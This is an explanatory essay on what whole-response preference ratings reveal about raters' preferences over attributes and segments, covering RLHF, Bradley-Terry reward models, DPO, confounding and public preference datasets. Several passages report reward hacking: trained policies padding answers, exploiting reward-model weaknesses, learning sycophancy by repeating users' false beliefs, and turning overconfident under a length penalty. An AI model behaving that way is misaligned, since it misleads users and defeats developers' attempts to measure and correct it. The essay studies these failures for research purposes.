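# What ratings of whole AI responses reveal and hide about raters' preferences over the parts

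## How ratings of whole responses train a language model

Developers train language models partly on whole-response ratings, each of which is a person's single judgment of an entire response. The rater reads a question and two answers and marks the better one, or gives a single answer a score or a thumbs up. A response contains many things that a rater could like or dislike separately, and the rating does not show which of them led to it.

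Suppose a parent tells a chatbot that sugar makes their six-year-old hyperactive, and asks how to keep the child calm at a birthday party. The belief is common but false, since controlled trials have found no effect of sugar on children's behaviour. One answer says curtly, in two sentences, that sugar does not make children hyperactive and that the noise and excitement of the party are the more likely cause. The other answer is warm and long. It offers sympathy, agrees that sugar is to blame, and gives a page of suggestions. Some would help at any party, such as a quiet corner or an early finish, while others, such as swapping the cake for fruit, would not improve the child's mood.

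A rater reads both answers and picks the warm one. The dataset records the question, the two answers and which one the rater chose. That record would be the same whether the rater liked the sympathy, liked the number of suggestions, shared the belief about sugar, or noticed and disliked the mistake but thought the useful advice outweighed it.

A part is anything in a response that a rater could like or dislike by itself, and it is either an attribute or a segment. An attribute is a property of the response, such as its accuracy, length, confidence or agreement with the user. A segment is a piece of the response, such as a passage, a sentence, a reasoning step, or a token (the word or fragment of a word that a language model produces at each step). The warmth of the long answer is an attribute, and the sentence that blames sugar is a segment. A segment can have several attributes, and some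 attributes don't belong to any one segment. The sentence about sugar is both inaccurate and agreeable to the parent, while the answer's length is a property of the whole answer. Finding out how much raters care about accuracy is therefore a different problem from finding out which sentence lowered the answer's rating, though a developer has only the same rating to work from in both cases.

### From choices to a score

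Ratings usually shape a model's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used RLHF to train simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT.

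Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the InstructGPT recipe as canonical and divides it into three steps: train a model that can follow users' questions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model. Preference training is now one stage among several. Developers also train models on example answers and on tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

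The training data consists of paired comparisons, each with one prompt, two responses, and a mark for the preferred one. Ouyang and colleagues collected theirs by asking about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Ranking four responses yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a different rater would have reversed a fair share of the marks.

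A reward model turns these marks into a score for any response, including responses that no rater has seen. In the InstructGPT recipe it is itself a language model, modified so that it reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number, $r$. The link between scores and choices is a statistical formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

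Christiano and colleagues compare a reward model's scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points gives an estimate of the chance that one defeats the other. Suppose the reward model gives a warm answer 2.0 and a curt answer 1.0. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater picks the warm answer is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Equal scores would give 50%, and a gap of 3 would give about 95%. Because the prediction depends only on the gap, scores of 102 and 101 would also give about 73%, so a score of 2.0 alone is no evidence that a response is good.

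Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each choice pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, in proportion to the probability the model had given to the opposite result. With the scores above, a rater who picks the warm answer produces a small push (0.27), and a rater who picks the curt answer produces one nearly three times as large in the other direction (0.73). If 73 raters in 100 choose the warm answer, the pushes balance when the gap between the two scores is about 1. Training does not use the raters' reasons, so the reward model can learn about warmth or accuracy only from patterns across thousands of pairs. Lambert describes the quantity it estimates as "How good is this whole answer?"

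Some developers have since changed the form of the reward model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the current reward model of Reflection, an AI company. It is a language model that compares each new response with a fixed rival answer, using a written list of nine attributes, and returns one of five verdicts, from strongly against to strongly in favour. Reflection calibrates the model against fresh human ratings. The list makes the criteria explicit, but the training signal is still one number between 0 and 1 for the whole response.

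### From the score to behaviour

In the last step, the language model serves as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The policy generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more probable. Raters take no part in this step. Ouyang and colleagues ran it on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels.

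Pushing for score alone would carry the policy towards responses unlike anything the raters judged, where the reward model's scores are guesses. Developers therefore commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write out the resulting goal. Put in terms of a single response $A$, the policy should make this quantity as large as possible, on average over the prompts and over the responses it generates:

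$$r(A) - \beta \,\big(\ln p(A) - \ln p_0(A)\big)$$

Here $p(A)$ is the probability the policy now gives the response, $p_0(A)$ is the probability it gave before this step began, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from $p_0(A)$. The penalty keeps the policy's responses close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. It also preserves variety, since without it the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

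The exact solution to this objective shows how much a modest preference can change the policy. The best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results to sum to one. Say the starting policy was four times as likely to produce the curt answer as the warm one, and the warm answer's reward is higher by 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds shift by a factor of $e^{2}$, about 7.4, and the warm answer becomes nearly twice as likely as the curt one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the policy almost never produces the curt answer, although 27 raters in 100 preferred it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that errors in combining people's preferences that look minor in the reward model can grow large once a policy is optimized against it.

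In the InstructGPT set-up, the policy receives a prompt, produces a response and gets one reward from the reward model for the whole response before the episode ends. If the warm answer scores well, training tends to make its false sentence about sugar more likely, along with its useful advice.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but it calculates a response's score from how much more likely the response has become than it was under the starting policy. DPO is easier to run, and *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls it a standard alternative for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Because it uses the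 same pairs, DPO provides no additional information about the rater's reasons.

### Values, correlations and learned behaviour

What the rater values can differ from what the rater's choices correlate with, which can in turn differ from what the trained model learns to produce, though the three are easy to confuse.

A rater who values accuracy above everything may still pick the warm answer because they didn't notice the mistake about sugar. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) describes a rater who compares two answers to a medical question and prefers the more cautious one to a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. That choice doesn't show how much the rater cared about caution or brevity, or how they would choose between two longer answers. Choices also depend on the instructions raters receive. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness when they collected training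 data, then asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Under those two instructions, the same person could reasonably choose differently between the two answers about sugar.

Raters' choices can correlate with an attribute that they don't value for its own sake. In another of Zhao's examples, raters prefer detailed answers because the terse ones leave out important qualifications. Length then predicts the choices, and a reward model may use it. The correlation also depends on which responses the raters compare. Reflection collected new ratings every two weeks as Beam improved, and found that "coverage" (whether a response deals with every relevant part of the request) at first had the largest weight in overall preferences. For later, stronger versions, coverage had less weight and "focus" (the absence of tangents and filler) had more. This could happen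 without the raters' preferences changing. The later versions probably nearly all covered the request, so coverage no longer separated the better response from the worse one.

The model learns to produce whatever raises the score, which may not be what led raters to choose the responses they did. In Zhao's length example, a policy trained on the reward model can start to pad its answers, keeping them long but dropping the qualifications that made length a good sign. Reflection's reward model also favoured longer responses, so the team subtracted a penalty for length from the reward. In the first version of the team's recipe, quality on a separate test peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model's weaknesses.

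False beliefs are a harder case than length. Rafailov and colleagues remark that a model should be aware of a misconception that half of all people hold, but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Preference training is supposed to select the right behaviour from what the model knows, but it may fail if raters share the misconception or reward the warmth of answers that happen to repeat it. The model could then learn sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, even though no rater asked for it. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3, so ratings of whole responses can improve accuracy. But InstructGPT could still miss a false premise in a user's request, the same mistake a warm answer makes when it repeats a user's misconception.

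### Why developers ask for whole-response ratings

Raters are asked for so little mainly because comparing is fast. The contractors who compared video clips for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per pair, and whole experiments needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Comparing text takes longer because the rater has to read both answers, but it is still much less work than writing a good answer or annotating a bad one. It can also be easier than scoring, since, as Zhao points out, a rater may be confident about which of two responses is better with no idea whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1.

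Whole-response ratings also need no list of qualities drawn up in advance, so they can capture qualities that nobody thought to list. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where people can recognize good behaviour but can't specify or demonstrate it. Their example was a robot that scrambles an egg, a goal nobody knows how to define in terms of the robot's sensors. Much of what makes an answer good is similarly hard to specify. Lambert imagines a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, while a gentler one acknowledges the stress and suggests one quick run-through and then rest. Most people could say which reply they would prefer, but far fewer could have written the rule that separates them, and a developer who scored only accuracy and completeness would have missed the difference.

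Developers can ask raters for more detail. Ouyang and colleagues had raters mark whether a response made things up or ignored an explicit constraint. They used these marks to evaluate models and trained the reward model on the rankings. Reflection asks for scores on all nine of its attributes along with the overall choice, from five raters per pair, on 200 to 300 prompts at a time. It found that a single "quality" factor lay behind the attribute scores and correlated with overall preference at 0.95. The longer questionnaire may therefore add fairly little to the overall choice for predicting which response wins.

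## What a choice between two wholes can reveal about the parts

Whether whole-response ratings determine a rater's preferences over the parts depends on which responses the rater compared, and on what one assumes about how people choose. The simplest assumption is that a response's value is a weighted sum of its attributes. If $x_1(A)$ measures how correct response $A$ is, $x_2(A)$ how flattering it is, and so on, then

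$$r(A) = w_1\,x_1(A) + w_2\,x_2(A) + \dots$$

Each weight $w$ expresses how much the rater cares about one attribute, and the weights are what a developer would like to know. The Bradley-Terry formula connects them to choices through the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that $A$ wins divided by the chance that $B$ wins. They equal the gap between the two scores, so log-odds of 1 again mean about 73% for $A$, and 2 means about 88%. With the weighted sum filled in,

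$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = w_1\big(x_1(A)-x_1(B)\big) + w_2\big(x_2(A)-x_2(B)\big) + \dots$$

A choice between two answers can only tell us about preferences over the ways they differ. If the two answers in every pair are equally long, length cancels out, and we can't learn whether raters like length, however many ratings we collect. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a way to train on the strength of preferences as well as their direction, adds that scores are comparable only between items or features connected by similar comparisons. If raters compare poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, we can't tell from their choices whether a good poem should score higher than a good recipe.

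A preference over a part is recoverable if enough ratings, together with stated assumptions, would determine it. Two parts are confounded if we can't separate their effects using the ratings. Segments can enter the sum just as attributes do, but a given sentence rarely appears in more than one response, so its weight is much harder to estimate.

### Correct and flattering

Suppose every answer is either correct or wrong, and either flattering or plain. In every pair, one answer is correct and flattering and the other is neither. Raters pick the first answer 88% of the time, so the log-odds are 2, and the weights on correctness and flattery must add up to 2. The raters may care only about correctness (weights 2 and 0), only about flattery (0 and 2), or equally about both (1 and 1). They may even dislike flattery and care a great deal about correctness (5 and −3). All of these weights predict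 the same choices, so more pairs of the same kind would not show which are right.

When raters choose between a correct, plain answer and a wrong, flattering one, the log-odds that they pick the correct answer equal the weight on correctness minus the weight on flattery, so these pairs show which weight is larger.

| Weights (correctness, flattery) | Correct and flattering beats wrong and plain | Correct and plain beats wrong and flattering |
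|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 0, 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 1, 1 | 88% | 50% |

One kind of pair gives the sum of the two weights and the other gives their difference, so we can work out both weights. The curt and warm answers about sugar also set correctness against flattery, but they differ in length and much else, so we can't conclude anything about the weights from that pair alone.

The precision of the answer depends on how many separating pairs there are. If $n$ raters judge such pairs and a share $p$ choose the correct answer, the standard error of the log-odds is about

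$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

When choices split evenly, this gives 0.63 for 10 pairs and 0.2 for 100. With 10 pairs, a 50% result is compatible with a true rate from about 22% to 78%, and the weight on correctness could be from 0.4 to 1.6. With 100 pairs, the range for the weight narrows to about 0.8 to 1.2. If only ten pairs in a dataset of 100,000 separate correctness from flattery, the full dataset estimates this weight no more precisely than those ten pairs would alone.

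Real attributes are rarely perfectly correlated. In a linear model, a correlation of $\rho$ between two attribute differences multiplies the number of pairs needed for a given precision by $1/(1-\rho^2)$, which is about 5 at a correlation of 0.9. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, measured how such correlation affects a reward model. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset with AI-generated scores for each response's truthfulness and instruction-following. They simulated a rater who gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following the rest, and trained reward models on that rater's choices without giving the models the scores.

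When the two attributes were uncorrelated in training, the reward model picked the winner in 69.3% of new pairs like those in training and 64.5% of pairs where the attributes were negatively correlated. When the training correlation was 0.9, its accuracy was 67.6% and 57.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer who tested only on pairs like those in training would have seen accuracy fall by less than two points. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the problem isn't limited to extreme cases.

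Researchers in other fields avoid this problem through experimental design. In conjoint analysis, which *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) describes as one of the most widely used quantitative tools for eliciting preferences, people choose repeatedly between alternatives whose attributes the researcher varies systematically. The alternatives are usually columns in a table with a row for each attribute, so the researcher can easily change one attribute and leave the others alone. This is harder with an AI response, because rewriting it to be less flattering may well make it shorter or less clear too. The same paper uses a language model to turn each set of attributes into a written scenario, which makes the choice more natural but could reintroduce differences that the design was meant to exclude.

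### Attributes that nobody measured

A researcher who wants the weight on length has to measure everything else that raters care about and that varies with length. Otherwise the length weight absorbs part of the missing attribute's effect, an error known as omitted-variable bias. With one measured attribute and one omitted attribute in a linear model, the estimate comes out on average as

$$\hat{w}_1 = w_1 + w_2\,d$$

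where $d$ is how much the omitted attribute changes, on average, for each unit of the measured one. Suppose raters slightly dislike length, at −0.2 per hundred words, and give 1 point for each important qualification. If every extra hundred words brings half a qualification on average, the estimated weight on length is −0.2 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.3. Raters who dislike length then appear to like it, and collecting more pairs only makes the researcher more confident in the wrong number. The formula is approximate for choices, where omitting an attribute that matters also shrinks the other weights towards zero, even if the omitted attribute is unrelated to them.

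The missing variable can be a fact about the rater. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and also like detailed answers more than other users do. If users write their own prompts and then judge the responses, a reward model may learn to favor jargon in general. To measure this effect, they used HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which raters judged some conversations for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and added synthetic judgments of each conversation under the other goal. When the rater's goal and the kind of prompt always went together in training, all three reward models they tried scored just under 55% on prompts paired with the other goal. The models received the goal as an input but couldn't use it properly, because the goal and the kind of prompt had never varied separately in training. All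 three improved when the training data included both kinds of prompt under each goal.

### Attributes that matter in combination

In the weighted sum, flattery adds the same amount to a correct answer as to a wrong one. Suppose instead that raters enjoy flattery in correct answers and find it grating in wrong ones, so they choose the flattering answer 88% of the time when both answers are correct and 27% of the time when both are wrong. If half the pairs in a dataset are correct and half are wrong, raters choose the flattering answer 57% of the time overall. If the developer's model improves until 90% of the pairs are correct, that rises to 82%. Raters' preferences haven't changed, so any single "weight on flattery" would partly reflect the mix of correct and wrong answers in the dataset.

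The usual fix is to add a term for the product of two attributes, so that the combination has its own weight. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) writes the reward with a term for each attribute and one for each pair. Reflection's list of nine attributes would need 36 such products, and each one's weight can be estimated only if the data contain enough responses with the relevant combinations. The paper's theoretical argument therefore assumes that only a few of the terms matter. That seems a reasonable guess about raters, but their choices alone don't establish it.

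Attributes of the prompt cause the same problem. They cancel out of the weighted sum because both answers share them, but they can still change what raters want from an answer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the ideal summary is more concise than the ideal piece of creative writing, so no single weight for conciseness fits both tasks. Attributes can also interact in raters' perception, as in the halo effect, where one striking quality changes how raters judge the others.

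### Raters who want different things

Datasets usually pool many raters, and their combined choices can match weights that none of them has. In the 1-and-1 row of the table, every rater cares equally about correctness and flattery. Two equal camps, one that cares only about correctness (2 and 0) and one that cares only about flattery (0 and 2), would produce exactly the same totals. Both camps choose the correct, flattering answer 88% of the time. On the separating pairs, the first camp chooses the correct answer 88% of the time and the second 12%, which averages to 50%.

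A third kind of pair would also reveal the camps, but the difference is small. A correct, plain answer beats a wrong, plain one 73% of the time among the 1-and-1 raters and 69% of the time in the divided population, and it takes roughly 500 pairs to tell those rates apart with any confidence. Showing the same rater two separating pairs is much more efficient. In the divided population, a rater favours the same attribute both times in 79% of cases, compared with 50% if everyone is 1-and-1.

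Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version of this. When choices are anonymous and raters must pick a side, an even split could come from people answering at random, lasting disagreement between camps, or people with no preference being forced to choose. Asking the same rater repeatedly measures the lasting disagreement, letting raters abstain measures the indecision, and determining all the quantities requires both. The proof assumes that a rater's repeated answers are independent, so repeated questions would overstate the lasting disagreement if raters remembered their first answers and repeated them.

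Pooling also changes what the reward model learns. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that a mixture of Bradley-Terry raters does not in general follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and that anonymous choices can't reveal the average reward across types of user. In one example, a third of users strongly favour long summaries, a third strongly favour short ones, and a third mildly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have a higher average reward than medium ones (1.33 against 1). But medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons with either, because a mild preference for medium still produces a vote most of the time, and a strong preference for long or short can't produce more than one vote per comparison. Preference training on these choices ranks the medium summary first, although no group strongly favours it.

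The outcome can also depend on which other responses were in the comparisons. Shirali and colleagues show this in an example with two equally large groups of users and three responses. DPO reverses its ranking of two of the responses when the third's share of the sampled alternatives rises from 2% to 4%, and more data would not remove the effect. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, explain why such effects occur. If no set of scores reproduces the choice probabilities exactly, Bradley-Terry training finds the closest approximation, giving more weight to the pairs that raters compared more often.

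Some questions about groups require more than pairwise choices. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise choices can't show whether people who value one response highly also tend to value another, and uses choices among three responses instead. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that pairwise choices can't determine both a response's average reward and the spread around it. Adding judgments of each response against two fixed standards would determine both, if the rewards follow a bell curve.

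### Raters who miss things

So far every rater has noticed everything in both answers. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, drops that assumption and proposes that choices follow

$$\text{log-odds} = \text{default} + \text{attention} \times \text{difference in reward}$$

Reward here means the value the rater would assign after careful thought. Attention is a non-negative multiplier that shrinks differences in reward that are hard to see. The default is a pull towards one answer for reasons unrelated to that careful judgment, such as its place on the screen or a familiar layout. A near-even split can therefore mean that the answers are about equally good, or that one is much better and few people noticed. Bradley-Terry training treats both as small differences in reward, so it underestimates the difference when few raters notice a subtle error in a fluent answer.

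Xing proves that choice probabilities alone can't separate reward, attention and default. Whatever the rewards and the attention for each pair, the data fit perfectly if the default is set to the observed log-odds minus attention times the difference in reward. If the warm answer about sugar beats the curt one 73% of the time, for example, the log-odds are 1. The warm answer may be better by 1, with full attention and no default. Or the curt answer may be better by 2, with attention at a half and a default of 2 in favour of warmth, since 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1.

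A model with a free default for every pair could fit any set of choices, so the result is less surprising than it may sound. It matters because only information from outside the choices can rule out the bad explanations, so a larger reward model or more of the same ratings won't help. Setting every default to zero helps only partly. The majority in each pair then favours the better answer, but its size still depends on both attention and reward, which can mislead a reward model. In Xing's example, the true rewards of $A$, $B$ and $C$ are 2, 1 and 0. At one setting, raters choose $A$ over $B$ and $A$ over $C$ 60% of the time each, and $B$ over $C$ 88% of the time because that difference is easy to see. Every majority is right, yet the fitted scores put $B$ above $A$, because $B$'s large win over $C$ outweighs its narrow loss to $A$.

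If attention is also the same for every pair, Bradley-Terry recovers the rewards up to a constant factor. This assumption can be partly tested, because the log-odds should then add up. If $A$ beats $B$ by 0.4 and $B$ beats $C$ by 2, $A$ should beat $C$ by 2.4, or about 92% of the time. In the example, $A$ beats $C$ only 60% of the time. Xing ran a similar test on 15,001 filtered votes on 32 models from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two language models. The part of the log-odds that did not add up was 4.2% of the total variation, compared with an average of 2.5% from chance alone (p = 0.008). So no single set of scores fits the votes exactly, but the misfit is small, and pooling different visitors and prompts could have caused it without any lapse of attention. Passing the test would not be conclusive either, because the log-odds can add up perfectly when raters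 habitually like a certain layout. The fitted score is then the reward plus the liking for the layout.

Other measurements can supply information that the choices lack. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Each choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference, but response times carried some, falling from an average of 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. Judging angles is much simpler than judging essays, so it is unclear how well this transfers. A developer could also randomize the order of the answers to reveal whether raters default to one position. Telling half the raters about the error before they choose would test the sugar question more directly. If the curt answer does much better with that half, the others probably didn't notice the error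 or didn't know it was one.

### Raters who are torn

A rater can notice everything in two responses and still be unable to choose between them. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a person who has several priorities and keeps separate tallies of the evidence for each option. The person is indifferent if both tallies are low, and in conflict if both are high and close together. The weighted sum keeps only the difference between the tallies, so it treats someone torn between honesty and kindness like someone choosing between two near-identical answers. In the paper's interviews about who should receive a donated kidney, 18 of 20 participants showed signs of indecision.

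When undecided people are forced to choose, the effect on the estimated weights depends on how they break the tie. Flanigan and Si simulated people who were sometimes undecided, using 40 sets of weights on five attributes and a learner that assumed ordinary Bradley-Terry choices. When undecided people flipped a coin, followed their most important priority, or picked the candidate most like themselves, the error in the learned weights was between 14% and 24% of the largest possible error. When people fell back on their top priority, the learner overestimated how much they cared about it. Decisions based on the learned weights lost only 0.5% to 2.6% on average compared with the best available, but 17% to 39% in the worst cases. The errors in the weights matter to a developer who wants to know what people value, but they may hardly matter to one who wants decent choices on typical cases.

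In simulations, letting people say they were undecided helped a learner estimate their weights much better. At a moderate level of indecision, the learner's total error in the weights fell below 0.05, on a scale that runs to 2, after about 25 questions. A learner given only forced choices still had an error of 0.16 after 100 questions, even though those choices followed the assumed formula exactly. An undecided answer is informative because it shows that the considerations on each side nearly balance, or that none of them matters much. Asking people which of these was true gave almost no further improvement. The simulated learner knew the relevant attributes and how people respond, so the gains with real raters would probably be smaller.

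Some priorities concern a chatbot's responses taken together. For example, a person may want it to be even-handed across political questions. Flanigan and Si prove that for the purest priorities of this kind, comparisons made one case at a time can't determine at all how much weight the person gives them.

### Is it enough to predict the choice?

A developer might reply that none of this matters much, because a reward model only has to predict which response people will choose, and it can do so without the right explanation. In the worked example, weights of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all predict the original choices perfectly. Pukdee and colleagues give this view some mathematical support. They show that if Bradley-Terry scores can represent the choice probabilities, ideal training recovers those probabilities for the pairs that raters actually compare, whatever process produced the choices.

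Training a policy can apply the reward model to answers that those pairs never contained, such as wrong, flattering ones and correct, plain ones. The three sets of weights rank these two kinds of answer completely differently. Under the training goal described earlier, with a penalty strength of 0.5, training with weights of (2, 0) multiplies the odds of the correct, plain answer against the wrong, flattering one by $e^4$, or about 55. Training with weights of (0, 2) divides them by the same amount. Flattery is also probably easier to produce than correctness, so training with the second set of weights does little to keep the policy's answers correct. The drop to 57.8% in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment is a milder version of the same failure.

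Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, observed something similar in an actual training run. They trained a small language model against a reward model and subtracted a penalty for length, a common remedy for padding. The answers got shorter as intended, but they also became more confident, and the model's accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Its multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Neither confidence nor accuracy moved when the researchers trained without the penalty, so the penalty was responsible. The researchers also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem to another attribute, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response. Measuring several attributes in the trained model's own responses can distinguish the two. None of the 30 published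 corrections they reviewed reported the evidence needed to do this.

The best defence of pure prediction is that developers can keep collecting ratings on what the current policy produces, as Reflection does every two weeks. Wrong, flattering answers then enter the data soon after the policy starts to produce them, and raters who object can rate them lower. This works only to the extent that raters notice the errors, which they may not if they share the user's false belief.

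## Public preference datasets and leaderboards: length, layout and refusals

Companies and universities have published large datasets of people's choices between chatbot answers. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) analysed seven of them. One contains votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena, now Arena), and another contains preferences among Reddit replies. HH-RLHF contains judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. In PRISM and Community Alignment, people discussed values with language models. PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture are collections for training models. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so their results can't show how much raters care about correctness on such questions.

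### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues call an attribute a measurable preference if it varies between the two responses in a pair, so that raters' choices could show whether they like it. An expressed preference is an attribute that predicts which response raters chose. If both responses in every pair reflect secular values, or both reflect traditional ones, the dataset can't measure a preference between the two.

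The responses alone determine which preferences ratings can measure, so a developer can check this before paying for any ratings. PRISM and Community Alignment show why the check is worthwhile. Both projects gave participants the same instructions for starting conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the topic. Community Alignment asked one model for four responses with "diverse values", and these differ more in content, such as whether they discuss social justice or offer practical steps instead of advice about mindset. A researcher who wanted to know whether people prefer a luxury holiday or a budget one would learn more from Community Alignment, however carefully PRISM's raters made their choices.

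### Finding attributes without a list

The researchers wanted to find attributes that nobody had thought to look for. They began by converting each response into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and subtracting one embedding from the other. The result represents how the two responses differ, but its individual numbers have no obvious interpretation.

They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small neural network that represents each input with a few active features and tries to reconstruct the input from them. Theirs had 32 features for each dataset, of which about four were active for a typical pair of answers. Because only a few features are active at a time, each one tends to represent a difference that recurs across many pairs. Using more features led to more redundancy and hardly improved predictions.

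The researchers named each feature by giving a language model five response pairs in which the feature was strongly active and asking what distinguished the responses. Typical descriptions were "uses emojis" and "answers directly without clarifying questions". A second language model then used only the description to judge which response in each of 300 other pairs had more of the attribute. The researchers kept the feature if those judgments correlated significantly with the feature's actual values.

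Only the last step uses the raters' choices. For each feature, the researchers fitted

$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell$$

where $z$ is the feature's value for the pair, positive if $A$ has more of it, and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. The constant $\alpha$ captures any general tendency to choose $A$. They report $\beta$ as a change in win rate, which compares a response's predicted chance of winning when it has more of the attribute with its chance when its rival does, at the same difference in length. A change of −31 points would mean, for example, 34.5% against 65.5%.

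The features predict choices fairly well. Movva and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen win than to a randomly chosen loss, where guessing scores 0.5. The features averaged 0.672, and a reward model trained on the same choices averaged 0.766. They put the features' share of the reward model's gain over guessing at 67%, although the two averages give 65%. The rest of the gain could come from rarer attributes, combinations of attributes, or differences that the embeddings miss. An embedding probably represents tone better than truth, since "sugar affects children's behaviour" and "sugar doesn't affect children's behaviour" use nearly the same words.

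Some Community Alignment raters explained their choices in writing. As another check, a language model compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features active in the same pair of responses. At least one active feature matched 60.4% of the explanations, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random. The features therefore capture some of what raters recognize as reasons, but about 40% of the explanations matched none. The explanations are also an imperfect standard, because many are brief and people often misdescribe their own reasoning.

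### What wins in each dataset

Across the datasets, raters liked direct, relevant answers and preferred structured layout to plain paragraphs. In Community Alignment, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points. Most other preferences were specific to one or a few datasets.

| Dataset | Attribute | Change in win rate (points) | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
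| LMArena | Markdown layout (headings, lists, bold) | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual content | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Complies with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 | 23% |
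| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | 13% |

Community Alignment's raters tended to reject responses that brought up sustainability, probably because it was a digression rather than because they don't care about the environment. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. In addition, 75% of the raters describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to mark down sustainability in general, including in answers to people who asked about it.

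The datasets also differ on refusals. LMArena's voters strongly disliked them, while HH-RLHF's raters preferred a refusal when the request was violent or illegal. Differences in the instructions could explain much of this, since HH-RLHF asked raters to judge harmlessness in some conversations and LMArena lets visitors vote as they like. HH-RLHF's raters also disliked evasive answers in general, so a single weight on "declines to answer" would not describe even that dataset.

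To compare the datasets more directly, Movva and colleagues had a language model label the same attributes in 10,000 pairs from each. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on LMArena but was the most strongly disliked of the compared attributes in PRISM. Developers often mix such datasets for training, so the preferences may cancel out or give a model an average manner that none of the groups chose. To account for these differences, Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025), in *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, propose a regression that gives each attribute a shared weight and an adjustment for each domain. Concealing information can then count for a lot in safety questions and for little in recipes.

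Movva and colleagues caution that they can't be sure any of these attributes caused the choices. Each of their regressions controls only for length, so an attribute's weight can include the effect of anything else that tends to come with it, such as which model wrote the response. If the stronger models on LMArena use more Markdown, some of the 19 points comes from those models being better in other ways.

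### Relabelling the refusals

The refusal result on LMArena mostly concerns requests that a model should refuse. In the pairs where the feature was strongest, one response correctly declined a toxic request, the other often produced unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe one. The preference against avoiding sexual content did not change when the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal, 8.8% of the data, which suggests that voters disliked more than the refusal itself.

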